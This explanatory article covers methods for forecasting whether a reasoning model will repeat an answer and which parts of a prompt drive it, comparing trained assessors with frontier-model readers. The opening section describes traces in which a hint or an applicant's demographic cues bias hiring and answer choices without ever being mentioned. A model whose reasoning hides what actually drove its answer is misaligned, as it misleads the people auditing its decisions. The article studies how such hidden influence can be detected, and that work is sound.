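In these runs, the professor's opinion appeared in neither the prompt nor the reasoning, so it could influence the answer only through the sentences the model had written when the prompt still included it. A chain of thought can therefore transmit a hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

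Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. The hint slightly biases each of the many small choices involved in writing a trace, such as which fact to recall, how to describe an option and whether to reconsider. In their full set of traces, the word "Wait", which often introduces a change of mind, appeared 30 percent less often when the prompt included a hint. No single sentence has to be false, so a reader looking for a lie may not find one.

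The rise in hinted answers is weaker evidence than it first appears, because any trace that ends in B will lead the model to B once enough of it is in place, whether the original cause was a professor's hint, a misremembered fact or chance. Measuring how much of the rise is specific to the hint would require transplanting unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answer. The gradual slope and the rarity of the word "Wait" are better evidence for nudging, because a model that settled on the hinted answer in one step would probably show a sudden jump.

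The résumé experiment supports the same conclusion. The names suggested different genders and ethnicities, which Qwen3-8B's traces almost never mentioned. The researchers generated 500 traces for each version of each résumé, replaced names and pronouns with neutral words, and grouped the sentences by meaning. Some groups consistently pushed the decision one way. For example, sentences describing the candidate as overqualified made a refusal more likely. Differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the gap in decisions between Black women and White men, though this was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The figure comes from a regression, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the resampling results.

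A practised reader might learn to use the shortage of "Wait" as a cue, though a single trace with few uses of the word could also come from an easy question. The 100 unhinted runs that Macar and colleagues used to select the questions measure how the model answers when it starts afresh without the hint, which the transplant does not show.

### How many runs are enough

An estimate from a limited number of runs will usually miss the true rate by some amount. The typical size of the miss is the standard error, which for a true rate p and N independent runs is

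√(p(1 − p) / N)

At p = 0.7, this is about 0.14 for 10 runs and 0.05 for 100. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

Counterfactual sensitivity is harder to measure because it compares two estimated rates. In the kettle example, removing "I have shopped with you for years" lowers the refund rate from 80 to 50 percent. With 10 runs on each version, the standard error of that 30-point fall is about 20 points. With 100 runs on each, it is about 6 points.

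Levy and colleagues used 10 runs per prompt to create the labels for their assessor, meaning the values it learns to predict. If c of the n valid runs gave the same answer as the observed run, the label for rerun consistency is

(c − 1) / (n − 1)

Subtracting 1 leaves out the observed run, which would otherwise count as agreeing with itself. If seven of ten runs end in "refund" and three in "refuse", each refund run gets a label of 6/9, or 0.67, and each refusal gets 2/9, or 0.22.

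Their sensitivity label expresses the fall as a fraction of the original rate. If c_orig is the share of original runs that gave the answer and c_−s is the share after removing segment s, the label is

(c_orig − c_−s) / c_orig

with negative values set to 0. A fall from 80 to 50 percent therefore gets a label of 0.375, not 0.3. Setting negative values to 0 also biases the labels upwards. When a segment has no effect, chance will sometimes make the answer less common without it and sometimes more common, but only the first kind of error survives. At a true rate of 0.8 and with 10 runs per version, a segment that does nothing would get an average label of about 0.09.

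Levy and colleagues limit this problem by keeping only prompts where one answer appears in at least 70 percent of the original runs, because rates near 1 vary less from sample to sample. The filter also excludes the prompts on which the model's answers vary most, where a small edit might have a large effect, from their sensitivity data.

Noisy labels make a forecaster look worse than it is. Suppose the true rerun consistencies of two prompts are 0.7 and 0.8. If we estimate each from 10 runs, the estimates will put the prompts in the wrong order about 22 percent of the time and tie them another 18 percent. Even forecasts equal to the true values would not correlate perfectly with such labels.

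### What the labels cost

Measuring how sensitive an answer is to each of S segments takes N runs on the original prompt and N on each of the S shortened versions, or N(S + 1) in total. The four-sentence kettle message would take 50 runs at N = 10 and 500 at N = 100.

Levy and colleagues don't give a total for their study, but it can be estimated from their sample counts. Their sensitivity test set has 281 prompts with 16,320 labelled segments, or about 58 per prompt. At 10 runs per version, each prompt needs roughly 590 runs. The estimates below assume that the training prompts in each dataset average as many segments as its test prompts.

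| Dataset | Segments per test prompt | Estimated runs per prompt | Prompts | Estimated total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS (factual claims with evidence) | 32 | 330 | 2,000 | 651,000 |
| RuleTaker (logic problems) | 145 | 1,460 | 1,628 | 2,376,000 |
| TreeCut (maths word problems) | 14 | 150 | 2,000 | 305,000 |
| All three | 58 | 590 | 5,628 | 3,332,000 |

So labelling the whole sensitivity dataset took about 3.3 million runs, over 70 percent of them for the logic problems. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because these counts leave out the prompts and segments that Levy and colleagues ran and then discarded. The dataset for rerun consistency took only 45,000 runs, 10 for each of its 4,500 prompts.

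Once an assessor exists, each forecast needs only one pass over a trace that the target model has already written. Its owner has to recover the cost of the labels first. If D is the number of training prompts and Q is the number of later queries, then

cost of labels = D × N(S + 1)

cost of resampling every query instead = Q × N(S + 1)

If the queries are about as long as the training prompts and need the same number of runs, labelling one training example costs as much as resampling one query, however many runs that takes. The two total costs are therefore equal when Q = D. The sensitivity assessor had 4,784 training prompts, so the cost of labelling its data would be recovered after about 4,800 queries. For the rerun assessor, which had 3,825, it would take about 3,800. Including the validation and test prompts raises these figures to 5,628 and 4,500. A shop with 500 refund requests a day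 would reach either one in under two weeks.

In practice, the break-even point comes later. Training adds to the cost, although Levy and colleagues needed less than 24 hours on four Nvidia H200 chips for each assessor. The break-even point also doubles if the labels used ten runs per query when five would be enough for the shop's decision. A new version of the target model might behave differently enough to need new labels. The forecasts are also less accurate than a careful measurement, and a user can't improve them by paying for more runs.

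An auditor examining 200 past decisions would do better to resample them directly. At 590 runs each, that takes 118,000 runs, compared with about 2.8 million for an assessor's training labels alone. The shop has more reason to want an assessor because it has to decide about each request as it arrives. It could run the extra samples in parallel to save time, but it would still have to pay for them.

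Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is the amount of computation it requires, and they consider it better suited to offline analysis than to live monitoring. They suggest that choosing which positions to resample most heavily could reduce the computation needed.

### Getting by with fewer runs

People also resample models to get better answers. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, they run the model many times on one question and take the most common answer. Two methods from 2026 reduce the computation this takes, but neither measures how often a given answer would recur.

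In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each trace at 75 percent of its length and had the model write the rest again. Correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66 percent of its correct answers and 22 percent of its wrong ones, but the gap for Nemotron2-9B on the same problems was only about 7 percentage points.

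The method gives more weight to answers that reappear. In its strongest version, an answer that appears both before and after the cut gets a full vote, and one that appears once gets an eighth of a vote. Suppose three traces end in X but switch to three different answers when the model rewrites their last quarter, while two traces end in Y both times. X wins a majority vote over the original answers by three to two, but Y wins the weighted vote by 2 to 0.375.

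Majority voting improves on the accuracy of a single run up to some limit. The weighted vote achieved 99 percent of that improvement with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than majority voting, and at best 21 times fewer. It saved few tokens, or used more, where single runs were already nearly as accurate as the full vote.

The method estimates whether an answer is correct, not its rerun consistency, which is how often fresh runs repeat it. A rewrite from the 75 percent point keeps most of the old reasoning. If the first three quarters of a kettle trace contain reasons to refuse, the rewritten ending will probably refuse again, even though only 20 percent of fresh runs do. For a correct answer, rerun consistency equals the share of runs that are correct, and Iwase and colleagues found that correct answers reappear in rewrites more often as that share rises. The relationship was weak for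 wrong answers. The method also needs a visible trace that the model can continue, which many commercial services don't provide.

The other approach is to stop sampling as soon as the most common answer is clear. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, get more information from each run by using the probabilities the model assigns to all the answer options just before it answers. In one of their examples, a model assigned 26, 43, 21 and 10 percent to options A to D. An ordinary vote would record only the letter the model sampled.

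Their stopping rule works like a series of bets. For each pair of options, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets a fraction λ of the current wealth that option k is more likely than option j. After each run, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(θ_k − θ_j)

where θ_k and θ_j are the probabilities the model gave to the two options in that run. If k is not really ahead on average, the wealth has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 60 is at most 1 in 60. With four options, the leader has three rivals, so requiring a wealth of 60 against each one keeps the total risk of a wrong choice to 3/60, or 5 percent. If the leader were ahead of its closest rival by 0.3 in every run and the gambler bet half each time, the wealth would grow by 15 percent per run and pass 60 on the 30th. The actual algorithm averages over several values of λ because the best one isn't known in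 advance.

Huang and colleagues tested this on 90 questions from MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU, using stored runs of Qwen3-1.7B. The method needed 46 to 96 percent fewer runs than a stopping rule that uses only the chosen letters. However, they had artificially flattened the model's answer probabilities to produce close contests between options. The saving was smallest (from 46 runs to 25) when the leading option was about 61 points ahead, and largest (from 1,733 to 77) when it was about 10 points ahead.

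The method may save much less for reasoning models in normal use. With unaltered probabilities and a limit of 128 runs, it identified Qwen3-1.7B's most common answer in 90.8 percent of trials, compared with 89.3 percent for the better of the two letter-only rules. The gain was larger for Llama-3.2-1B, at 56.6 percent compared with 37.5 percent. According to Huang and colleagues' mathematical analysis, the extra information doesn't help when every run puts all its probability on one option. A model tends to be close to that situation once its trace has reached a conclusion.

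The rule finds the modal answer, which is the one the model gives most often. That answer may be wrong, and the rule doesn't measure how common it is. A modal answer could appear in 45 percent of runs or in 95 percent, which are very different rerun consistencies. The rule also isn't well suited to measuring counterfactual sensitivity. Removing the sentence about years of custom from the kettle message makes "refund" and "refuse" equally likely, so there is no modal answer to find, and the rule would usually keep sampling until it hit its limit. The 30-point fall that matters to an auditor would show up only in the rates.

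## Training an assessor to predict whether an answer will be repeated

Resampling every request takes a lot of compute, so Levy and colleagues resample only a set of training prompts and train an assessor on the counts. They trained one assessor to predict rerun consistency and another to predict counterfactual sensitivity, using the same target models, datasets and comparison methods for both. The rerun assessor does well on questions like those in its training data, but an untrained reader often does better on kinds of questions that were not in that data.

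### Models, questions and readers

The main target model is OLMo-3-7B-Think, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its developers released its training data, so Levy and colleagues could build test sets from questions it had not trained on. They repeated the main comparison on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, to check that the result wasn't specific to OLMo.

The questions come from three datasets. In FEVEROUS, the model reads a claim and some evidence from Wikipedia, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell. In RuleTaker, the model reads a list of facts and rules and decides whether a statement is true or false. TreeCut contains maths word problems whose answer is either a number or "unknown". All the answers are short enough for a simple program to extract and compare.

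For the rerun task, Levy and colleagues ran the target model 10 times on each of 1,500 prompts per dataset, at a temperature of 0.6. They stopped any run at 8,000 tokens and discarded every prompt on which at least one run hit that limit. Between 98.6 and 99.8 percent of runs finished within the limit, depending on the dataset, so the rule could have removed up to 14 percent of a dataset's prompts. The discarded prompts are the ones that led to the longest outputs, and the model may well be least consistent on them. The researchers left out TreeCut for Qwen because Qwen's traces on that dataset were so long.

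The untrained readers were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both far more capable than either target. Each reader received the prompt, the full trace and the answer, and estimated, from 0 to 1, how often the answer would recur. The researchers told the readers to predict stability, not correctness. They tried three wordings of these instructions on 100 evaluation cases and kept the one that worked best for each reader, which slightly favours the readers in the comparison. But they gave neither reader any examples of how often the target had repeated its answers.

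### From a trace to one number

Each trace's label is the share of the other runs on that prompt that gave the same answer. In the earlier example, the label was 0.67 for each of the seven refunds and 0.22 for each of the three refusals. The assessor trains on five of the ten runs on each prompt as separate examples, so two traces on one prompt can have very different labels. With 1,275 training prompts from each dataset, there are about 19,000 training traces in total.

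The assessor starts as a copy of the target model. Levy and colleagues remove the model's final step, which turns its internal numbers into probabilities for the next token, and add a new part, called a prediction head, that outputs the forecast instead.

For every token in the prompt, trace and answer, OLMo's network computes a list of 4,096 numbers. Traces differ in length, so the head must first reduce a varying number of these lists to a fixed number. It does this with 12 query vectors, which it learns during training. If h_t is the list for token t and q is a query, then, in simplified form, the head gives each token the weight

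w_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_s exp(q · h_s)

and computes the weighted average Σ w_t h_t. The dot product q · h_t is large when the two lists point in a similar direction, so each query picks out a certain kind of token. One query could in principle learn to find places where the model changes its mind, and another the last few sentences. The 12 averages then pass through two small layers, which produce a single score z, and 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns it into a forecast between 0 and 1.

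Training adjusts the head and the copied network together to reduce the mean squared error,

L = (1/N) Σ_i (forecast_i − label_i)²

The forecast that minimises squared error is the average label of all the cases the assessor can't tell apart. An assessor given only the kettle prompt would have to make the same forecast for all ten runs, and the best one would be 0.53, the mean of seven labels of 0.67 and three of 0.22. To do better, it needs something in the trace or the answer that separates the refunds from the refusals. Each label is noisy because it is based on at most nine other runs, but the errors go in both directions and tend to cancel when averaged over many similar examples.

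### How well the forecasts rank answers

On OLMo's test traces, the assessor's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.571 with the labels, compared with 0.305 for GPT-5.4 and 0.308 for Claude. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the assessor and either model is about 0.16 to 0.36. On Qwen3.5-2B, with only two datasets, the correlations were 0.740 for the assessor, 0.224 for GPT-5.4 and 0.267 for Claude.

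The results for OLMo vary a great deal between datasets:

| Test data | Assessor | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Answer likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 0.580 | 0.537 | 0.607 | 0.495 |
| RuleTaker | 0.627 | 0.245 | 0.069 | 0.057 |
| TreeCut | 0.140 | 0.058 | −0.043 | 0.098 |
| All three pooled | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 | 0.129 |

On FEVEROUS, Claude does better than the assessor by 0.027, which is best read as a tie. Each row for a single dataset covers 375 traces from only 75 prompts, so its standard error is between 0.05 (if the five traces on a prompt were independent) and 0.12 (if they were all alike). For the same reason, it is hard to be confident that the assessor's 0.140 on TreeCut is above zero.

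Most of the assessor's lead therefore comes from RuleTaker. This may be because a trace about a factual claim includes a discussion of the evidence, so a reader can see when the choice between "refutes" and "not enough information" was close. A logic trace might apply one rule after another in the same confident tone whether or not the next run would give the same answer. Levy and colleagues don't test this explanation.

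A forecaster can also get a higher pooled correlation by predicting that OLMo answers more consistently on one dataset than on another, even if it can't rank the answers within either. Averaging the three datasets' separate correlations removes that advantage. The average is 0.449 for the assessor, 0.280 for GPT-5.4 and 0.211 for Claude, so the assessor's lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks from 0.27 to 0.17, while its lead over Claude hardly changes.

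Claude does better when measured by Pearson correlation. Across the three datasets, the Pearson correlation is 0.667 for the assessor, 0.537 for Claude and 0.359 for GPT-5.4. On RuleTaker alone, Claude's Pearson correlation is 0.692, although its Spearman correlation is only 0.069. A gap this large can arise when nearly all answers are very consistent and a few are not. Suppose 95 of 100 answers always recur and 5 never do, and a forecaster gives the 5 a score of 0 and the rest random scores between 0.9 and 1. The forecaster has identified every unreliable answer, and its Pearson correlation is 0.99. Its Spearman correlation is only about 0.38, because most of the ranking consists of arbitrary differences among the 95. If RuleTaker's labels are distributed like this, the Spearman scores understate how useful Claude would be for catching the few answers likely to change.

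The baseline in the last column of the table takes little compute. It is the average log-probability that OLMo assigned to the tokens of its final answer, given everything before them. It predicts repetition fairly well on FEVEROUS and hardly at all on the other datasets. Once a trace has reached a conclusion, the model usually gives the next few tokens a probability close to 1, whichever conclusion it reached, so this probability is a poor guide to whether a fresh run would give the same answer.

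Levy and colleagues also had OLMo make forecasts from its own traces without any training. When a new prompt contained the question, the trace, the answer and the forecasting task, the correlation was −0.025. When the researchers replayed the original exchange and asked for the forecast as a follow-up question, the correlation rose to 0.159. The same network reaches 0.571 after training, so prompting alone recovers little of whatever information OLMo's weights hold about how consistently it answers. But a model with 7 billion parameters may also just be bad at estimating probabilities on request, and this control can't show whether OLMo misses the signal or detects it but can't turn it into a number.

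### What the reasoning adds

To find out which parts of the design matter, Levy and colleagues trained variants of the assessor with some of the input missing, or with different starting weights:

| What the assessor reads | Starting weights | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, reasoning and answer | OLMo's | 0.568 | 0.649 |
| Prompt and answer | OLMo's | 0.316 | 0.251 |
| Prompt | OLMo's | 0.348 | 0.279 |
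| Prompt, reasoning and answer | Random | 0.477 | 0.504 |
| Prompt, reasoning and answer | OLMo's, frozen, with only the head trained | 0.475 | 0.552 |

The top row differs slightly from the headline 0.571 because these versions use a separate validation set to choose the training checkpoint. Each row is a single training run, so small differences mean little. The gap between 0.316 and 0.348, for example, is too small for me to conclude that seeing the answer makes forecasts worse.

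The large drop from 0.568 to 0.316 is the study's best evidence that the reasoning contains information about reruns. Both versions of the assessor start from the same weights and train on OLMo's record, but only one is given the reasoning, so familiarity with the target can't explain the gap. The comparisons with GPT-5.4 and Claude don't control for familiarity.

The ablation doesn't show what kind of information the assessor gets from the reasoning. The version with random weights starts with no knowledge of English and is unlikely to learn much from 19,000 traces that each come with one number. Yet it reaches 0.477, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap between the version without reasoning and the full assessor. It probably relies on shallow features, such as how long the trace is or how often certain words occur.

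Length alone may help predict whether an answer will be repeated, because a model may write more when a question is hard for it, and its answers to hard questions may be less stable. None of the study's baselines uses length alone. Two papers on a related problem, telling right answers from wrong ones, suggest that such a baseline could be strong. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examines a popular score based on a model's confidence in each token it writes. Over 16 traces for each of 500 maths problems, ranking the traces by length did at least as well as ranking them by the score, and the score carried no information about correctness once the analysis accounted for length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.838 to 0.929 for length alone across eight models on a set of maths problems.

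If length explained most of the assessor's success, the reasoning would still help predict whether an answer will be repeated, but mostly through its token count. A fair test would compare traces of similar length. Ivanova and colleagues do something like this when they test whether a monitor can tell that a model is about to stop reasoning. Their test set contains equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases within each 500-token band.

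In the table, training only the head gives 0.475, so OLMo's internal numbers already contain much of the information needed to predict repetition, and training the whole network extracts more. Starting from OLMo's weights also works better than starting from random ones. This could be because any trained language model has already learned English and some logic, rather than because the assessor is a copy of the model it predicts. Starting from a different trained model of about the same size would test whether being a copy helps.

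Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what activates particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. A judge scored Llama's descriptions of its own features at 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B's descriptions of Llama's features at 70.3. In that task, though, the explainer receives Llama's internal activations, which a different model must first map onto its own representations.

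Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no such advantage when the predictor works from text. They trained Llama3-70B to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly, and it was right 77.6 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, given the same kind of training, was right 78.2 percent of the time. A reasoning trace is also text that another model can read, so this result seems closer to the rerun assessor's situation. If it carries over, people who can't copy a hosted model's weights could still use another model to forecast its behavior, provided they can see its traces.

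### Hidden signal or familiarity

Levy and colleagues conclude that a trace contains information about future behaviour that a naive reading misses. They also argue that the assessor's margin over the readers is a conservative estimate of what training adds, because the readers are bigger models and reason before they answer. The readers do have more general ability, but the assessor was trained on thousands of OLMo's traces and their outcomes, which the readers never saw. Some of its lead may come from patterns in the traces that an ordinary reading misses, but some also comes from learning OLMo's record, including which sorts of question OLMo tends to answer differently on a rerun.

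The version that reads only the prompt provides a baseline for judging how much the trace helps. It scores 0.348, slightly higher than both frontier models that read the whole trace. Some of that score probably comes from recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. Predicting from the prompt alone was the original meaning of "assessor", a term Xiao and colleagues attribute to a 2022 paper on models that predict another model's success from the question.

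Calibration, meaning whether forecasts match observed frequencies, matters less here than it might seem, because Spearman correlation depends only on how the answers are ranked. A reader that overestimates every answer by the same amount gets the same score, but one whose errors differ between datasets can score lower. Suppose a reader scores every maths answer near 0.9 and every logic answer near 0.7, but OLMo repeats its logic answers more often. The reader would then put most pairs of answers from different datasets in the wrong order, even if it ranked the answers within each dataset perfectly. A few examples from each dataset could correct this without any closer reading of the traces.

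Xiao and colleagues tested how far examples can take an untrained reader, although their task was to predict correctness and the answers were mostly a paragraph long. For each new case, they found the five most similar cases in the target's record and put them in the reader's prompt, marked right or wrong. The AUCs were as follows:

| Predictor | Target: Gemma3-27B | Target: Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
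| Qwen3-32B, no examples | 0.725 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3-32B, five examples | 0.796 | 0.862 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on the target's record | 0.811 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on eight models' records | 0.865 | 0.890 |

Five examples brought the 32-billion-parameter reader roughly level with a smaller predictor trained on thousands of cases from that target. The predictor trained on eight models' records still did better. The examples didn't help when the reader was the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, so a reader seems to need some ability before it can use them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 should easily be capable enough.

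Labelled examples don't always make a language model predict as well as a trained classifier, however. Ivanova and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a handful of labelled traces on a range of prediction tasks. With these examples and a tuned cutoff, it was the best of their language-model monitors, but the trained classifiers still did better on average. I expect examples would narrow the gap that Levy and colleagues report, but probably not close it on RuleTaker, where it is widest.

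What the reader is asked may also matter. In the rerun study, the reader had to give one number for overall stability under all three wordings. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini only the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and had it predict the final answer. They measured doubt by the entropy of that prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over several answers. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this detected wrong answers with an AUC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 from DeepSeek's own stated confidence.

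So an untrained and fairly weak reader recovered nearly everything DeepSeek could report about its own reliability. The traces may have been unusually easy to read, because Podolak and Verma added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop reasoning early, which would make it write out more alternatives. They also used only 270 questions, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so detecting errors isn't the same as predicting reruns. But the approach suits reruns well, since a list of the answers a model nearly gave is close to a list of the answers it might give next time. It could be tried on OLMo's traces without any training.

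### A dataset the assessor has not seen

Levy and colleagues tested transfer by training an assessor on two of the datasets and applying it to the third, before and after further training on that third dataset. The readers' scores from the main experiment, which involved no training on any dataset, make a useful comparison:

| Unseen dataset | Before further training | After further training | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
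|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 0.242 | 0.539 | 0.537 | 0.607 |
| RuleTaker | 0.005 | 0.438 | 0.245 | 0.069 |
| TreeCut | 0.118 | 0.193 | 0.058 | −0.043 |

Most of what the assessor learned from its two training datasets is specific to them. Before further training, it ranks RuleTaker answers no better than chance, and on FEVEROUS both readers score more than twice as high. It beats the readers only on TreeCut, where every score is low.

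An assessor that relied on length would behave this way. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found that length transferred worst of the signals it tested. Its AUC fell by between 0.079 and 0.220 for all eight models when it was applied to a benchmark it hadn't been fitted on. A long trace for a true-or-false puzzle might be a short one for a maths problem, so a rule about length from one dataset can fail on another. Other explanations fit equally well, including that OLMo expresses doubt about facts differently from doubt about logic.

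Recalibration wouldn't fix the rerun assessor, because it no longer ranks answers correctly and rescaling its scores can't restore the order. Recalibration did work for a correctness predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained on one set of general-knowledge questions. It ranked answers to another set as well as a predictor trained on that second set. Only its probabilities were off, and 5 percent of the new data was enough to correct them.

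Further training on the new dataset at least partly restores the assessor's performance. Levy and colleagues describe this as at most about 600 steps of fine-tuning, which covers the dataset's entire training split twice. For the rerun task, the split has 1,275 prompts with five traces each, so two passes take about 400 steps at 32 traces per step. Someone with a new kind of question would therefore need to run the target about 12,750 times to produce the labels, as many runs as the same dataset contributed to the original training. The study doesn't show how the assessor would do with 50 or 100 labelled prompts, which may be all a small user could produce.

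Levy and colleagues also ran a milder test of transfer, within a single dataset. They trained an assessor on three subsets of FEVEROUS and tested it on the fourth, which consists of numerical claims. It scored 0.311, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 0.223 and Claude at 0.173. All three scores are far below those for FEVEROUS as a whole. Poor transfer can't explain the lower scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude, which weren't trained on the other subsets. Answers about numerical claims may be harder to predict, or part of each method's score on the full dataset may come from telling the subsets apart.

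The shop's refund requests don't resemble any of the three datasets, so the published assessor would probably produce a weak ranking at best on customer messages. To get a useful assessor, the shop would first have to label its own requests. Until it had labeled enough of them, asking a frontier model to read each trace might well work better.

### What a forecast costs

Levy and colleagues estimate that the assessor uses less than 1/10,000 of the readers' compute. The figure is hard to check because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the size of its models, but by a simple count of operations, the estimated saving looks too large. A language model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so a reader with a trillion active parameters would do about 140 times as much work per token as OLMo. To reach a factor of 10,000, the reader would also have to process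 about 70 tokens for every token in the trace, or 280,000 tokens for a trace of 4,000, which seems far too many for a forecast of one number. The estimate may measure something else, such as time on the hardware. Even if the true factor is a few hundred, an assessor of OLMo's size still takes much less compute to run than a frontier model.

A team deciding whether to use an assessor would care more about how it compares with resampling, where it saves less. The assessor for OLMo is about the same size as OLMo, and reading a trace takes about as many operations as writing it, so one forecast takes about as many operations as one extra run, or a ninth as many as nine extra runs. Levy and colleagues put the saving at orders of magnitude. That is plausible for waiting time, because a network can read all the tokens of a finished trace at once but has to write a new one token by token. For operations,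 it would be true only if the team would otherwise have resampled a hundred times or more. These comparisons leave out the work of producing the labels, which the assessor would need several thousand requests to make up for.

It would help to know how many extra runs a forecast is worth. Levy and colleagues don't measure this, but a rough calculation is possible if true rerun consistencies are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of k extra runs that repeat the answer would then have a Pearson correlation with a label based on nine other runs of

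1 / √((1 + 2/k)(1 + 2/9))

This gives a correlation of 0.52 for one extra run, 0.64 for two and 0.70 for three. The assessor's Pearson correlation across the three datasets is 0.667, so on this assumption its forecast is about as informative as two or three extra runs, but uses only as many operations as one. Real consistencies are unlikely to be spread so evenly, and a different spread would change the result. A shop that can wait a minute could instead run the model three more times on each request. That would give a comparable estimate without any training, and it would work just as well on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

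## Training an assessor to predict which parts of the prompt matter

Levy and colleagues trained a second assessor to predict counterfactual sensitivity. It scores each removable part of the prompt by how much the answer depends on that part. It beats the same two untrained readers, though its margin on OLMo is much smaller than the rerun assessor's. It does almost as well without the reasoning as input.

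### From deletions to labels

A part is a bullet of evidence in a FEVEROUS prompt, a statement in a RuleTaker puzzle or a paragraph in a TreeCut problem. The researchers delete one part at a time and run each version of the prompt 10 times. The label for a part is the fall in the original answer's rate when that part is deleted, as a fraction of its rate with the full prompt. If OLMo answers "supports" in nine of ten runs on a factual claim, but in only three of ten without a certain bullet, the label for that bullet is (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9, or 0.67. A label of 1 means that OLMo never gave the original answer without the bullet.

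Levy and colleagues keep only prompts where at least 70 percent of the original runs agree, so the labels describe what supports the majority answer. The kettle prompt would usually pass this filter, since 80 percent of its runs end in "refund", and its labels would show which sentences support a refund. A customer whose single run ended in "refuse" is the most likely to want an explanation, but the dataset has no labels for minority answers like that.

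### Why the prompt appears twice

The rerun assessor condenses a whole trace into one number, while the sensitivity assessor produces one for each part of the prompt, or about 145 for an average RuleTaker puzzle. Computing these numbers at the prompt's own tokens would leave out the trace, because OLMo, like most language models, processes text from left to right, and what it computes at a token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. At "The lid cracked on Sunday", for example, it has not yet processed the trace, so its numbers there can't reflect how the trace uses that sentence.

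The researchers therefore add a second copy of the prompt at the end. The assessor reads the prompt, the reasoning, the answer and then the prompt again, and it makes its forecasts at the tokens of the second copy. Two small layers turn the network's numbers at each token t into a score z_t. For a segment s with |s| tokens, the forecast is

forecast_s = σ( (1/|s|) Σ z_t ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

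If a segment has three tokens with scores of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.9, their average is 0.7 and the forecast is 0.67. Training adjusts the whole network to reduce the cross-entropy, which for a label a and a forecast f is

−a ln f − (1 − a) ln(1 − f)

This is smallest when f equals a. The assessor scores every segment in a single pass, but someone has to specify where each segment begins and ends.

Repeating the prompt has the side effect of letting the model interpret each sentence in the second copy using the sentences that follow it, which it can't do in the first copy. This happens whether or not there is any reasoning between the copies.

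### A narrow lead over the readers

The table gives Spearman correlations for OLMo:

| Test data | Scored segments | Assessor | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 3,155 | 0.660 | 0.621 | 0.574 |
| RuleTaker | 11,740 | 0.668 | 0.601 | 0.649 |
| TreeCut | 1,425 | 0.840 | 0.804 | 0.775 |
| All three pooled | 16,320 | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |

The 95 percent intervals for the pooled scores are 0.701 to 0.756 for the assessor, 0.629 to 0.713 for GPT-5.4 and 0.650 to 0.727 for Claude. These intervals overlap, but comparing the forecasters on the same prompts is a more sensitive test. In that comparison, the assessor scores 0.059 higher than GPT-5.4 (interval 0.027 to 0.088, p = 0.011) and 0.041 higher than Claude (0.013 to 0.068, p = 0.037). These p-values are one-sided, so they test only whether the assessor is better. A two-sided test would roughly double them, to about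 0.02 and 0.07. On the rerun task, the assessor led each reader by about 0.26.

On Qwen3.5-2B the assessor's lead is larger, with a score of 0.653 against 0.417 for GPT-5.4 and 0.522 for Claude. This comparison excludes TreeCut, which was the easiest dataset for every forecaster on OLMo, but GPT-5.4 and Claude also scored well below their results on OLMo's other two datasets. Perhaps a 2-billion-parameter model relies more often on facts that a competent solver would ignore, which would mislead a reader who works out what the problem requires.

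RuleTaker supplies 11,740 of the 16,320 segments, or 72 percent, from only 81 puzzles. On those puzzles, the three forecasters have similar Pearson correlations, at 0.967 for the assessor, 0.961 for Claude and 0.949 for GPT-5.4. These high correlations suggest that a few statements in each puzzle are decisive and that all three forecasters find them. The lower Spearman scores would then come mostly from errors in ranking the many statements that hardly matter.

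The assessor's lead is clearest on FEVEROUS, where its Pearson correlation is 0.775, compared with 0.674 for GPT-5.4 and 0.578 for Claude. On the rerun task, by contrast, Claude matched the assessor on FEVEROUS, and most of the assessor's lead came from RuleTaker.

The readers' instructions may explain some of the gap. Levy and colleagues told both readers to answer 0 if the observed answer would still be more likely than a different one after the deletion, and 1 if a different answer would be more likely. When a deletion lowers an answer's rate from 90 to 60 percent, the label is 0.33, but the correct reply under that rule is 0. A reader that applied the rule literally could not have ranked partial effects, though the readers could return any number between 0 and 1 and so may not have applied it literally.

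The correlations also mix segments from different prompts, whereas an auditor looking at one refused refund wants to know which sentence of that message mattered most. A forecaster could do fairly well on the pooled measure by learning that single segments rarely matter in long prompts, even if it ranked the segments within each prompt poorly. The study reports no correlations within prompts. Pooling the datasets, at least, makes little difference, since the correlations for the three separate datasets average 0.723 for the assessor, 0.675 for GPT-5.4 and 0.666 for Claude.

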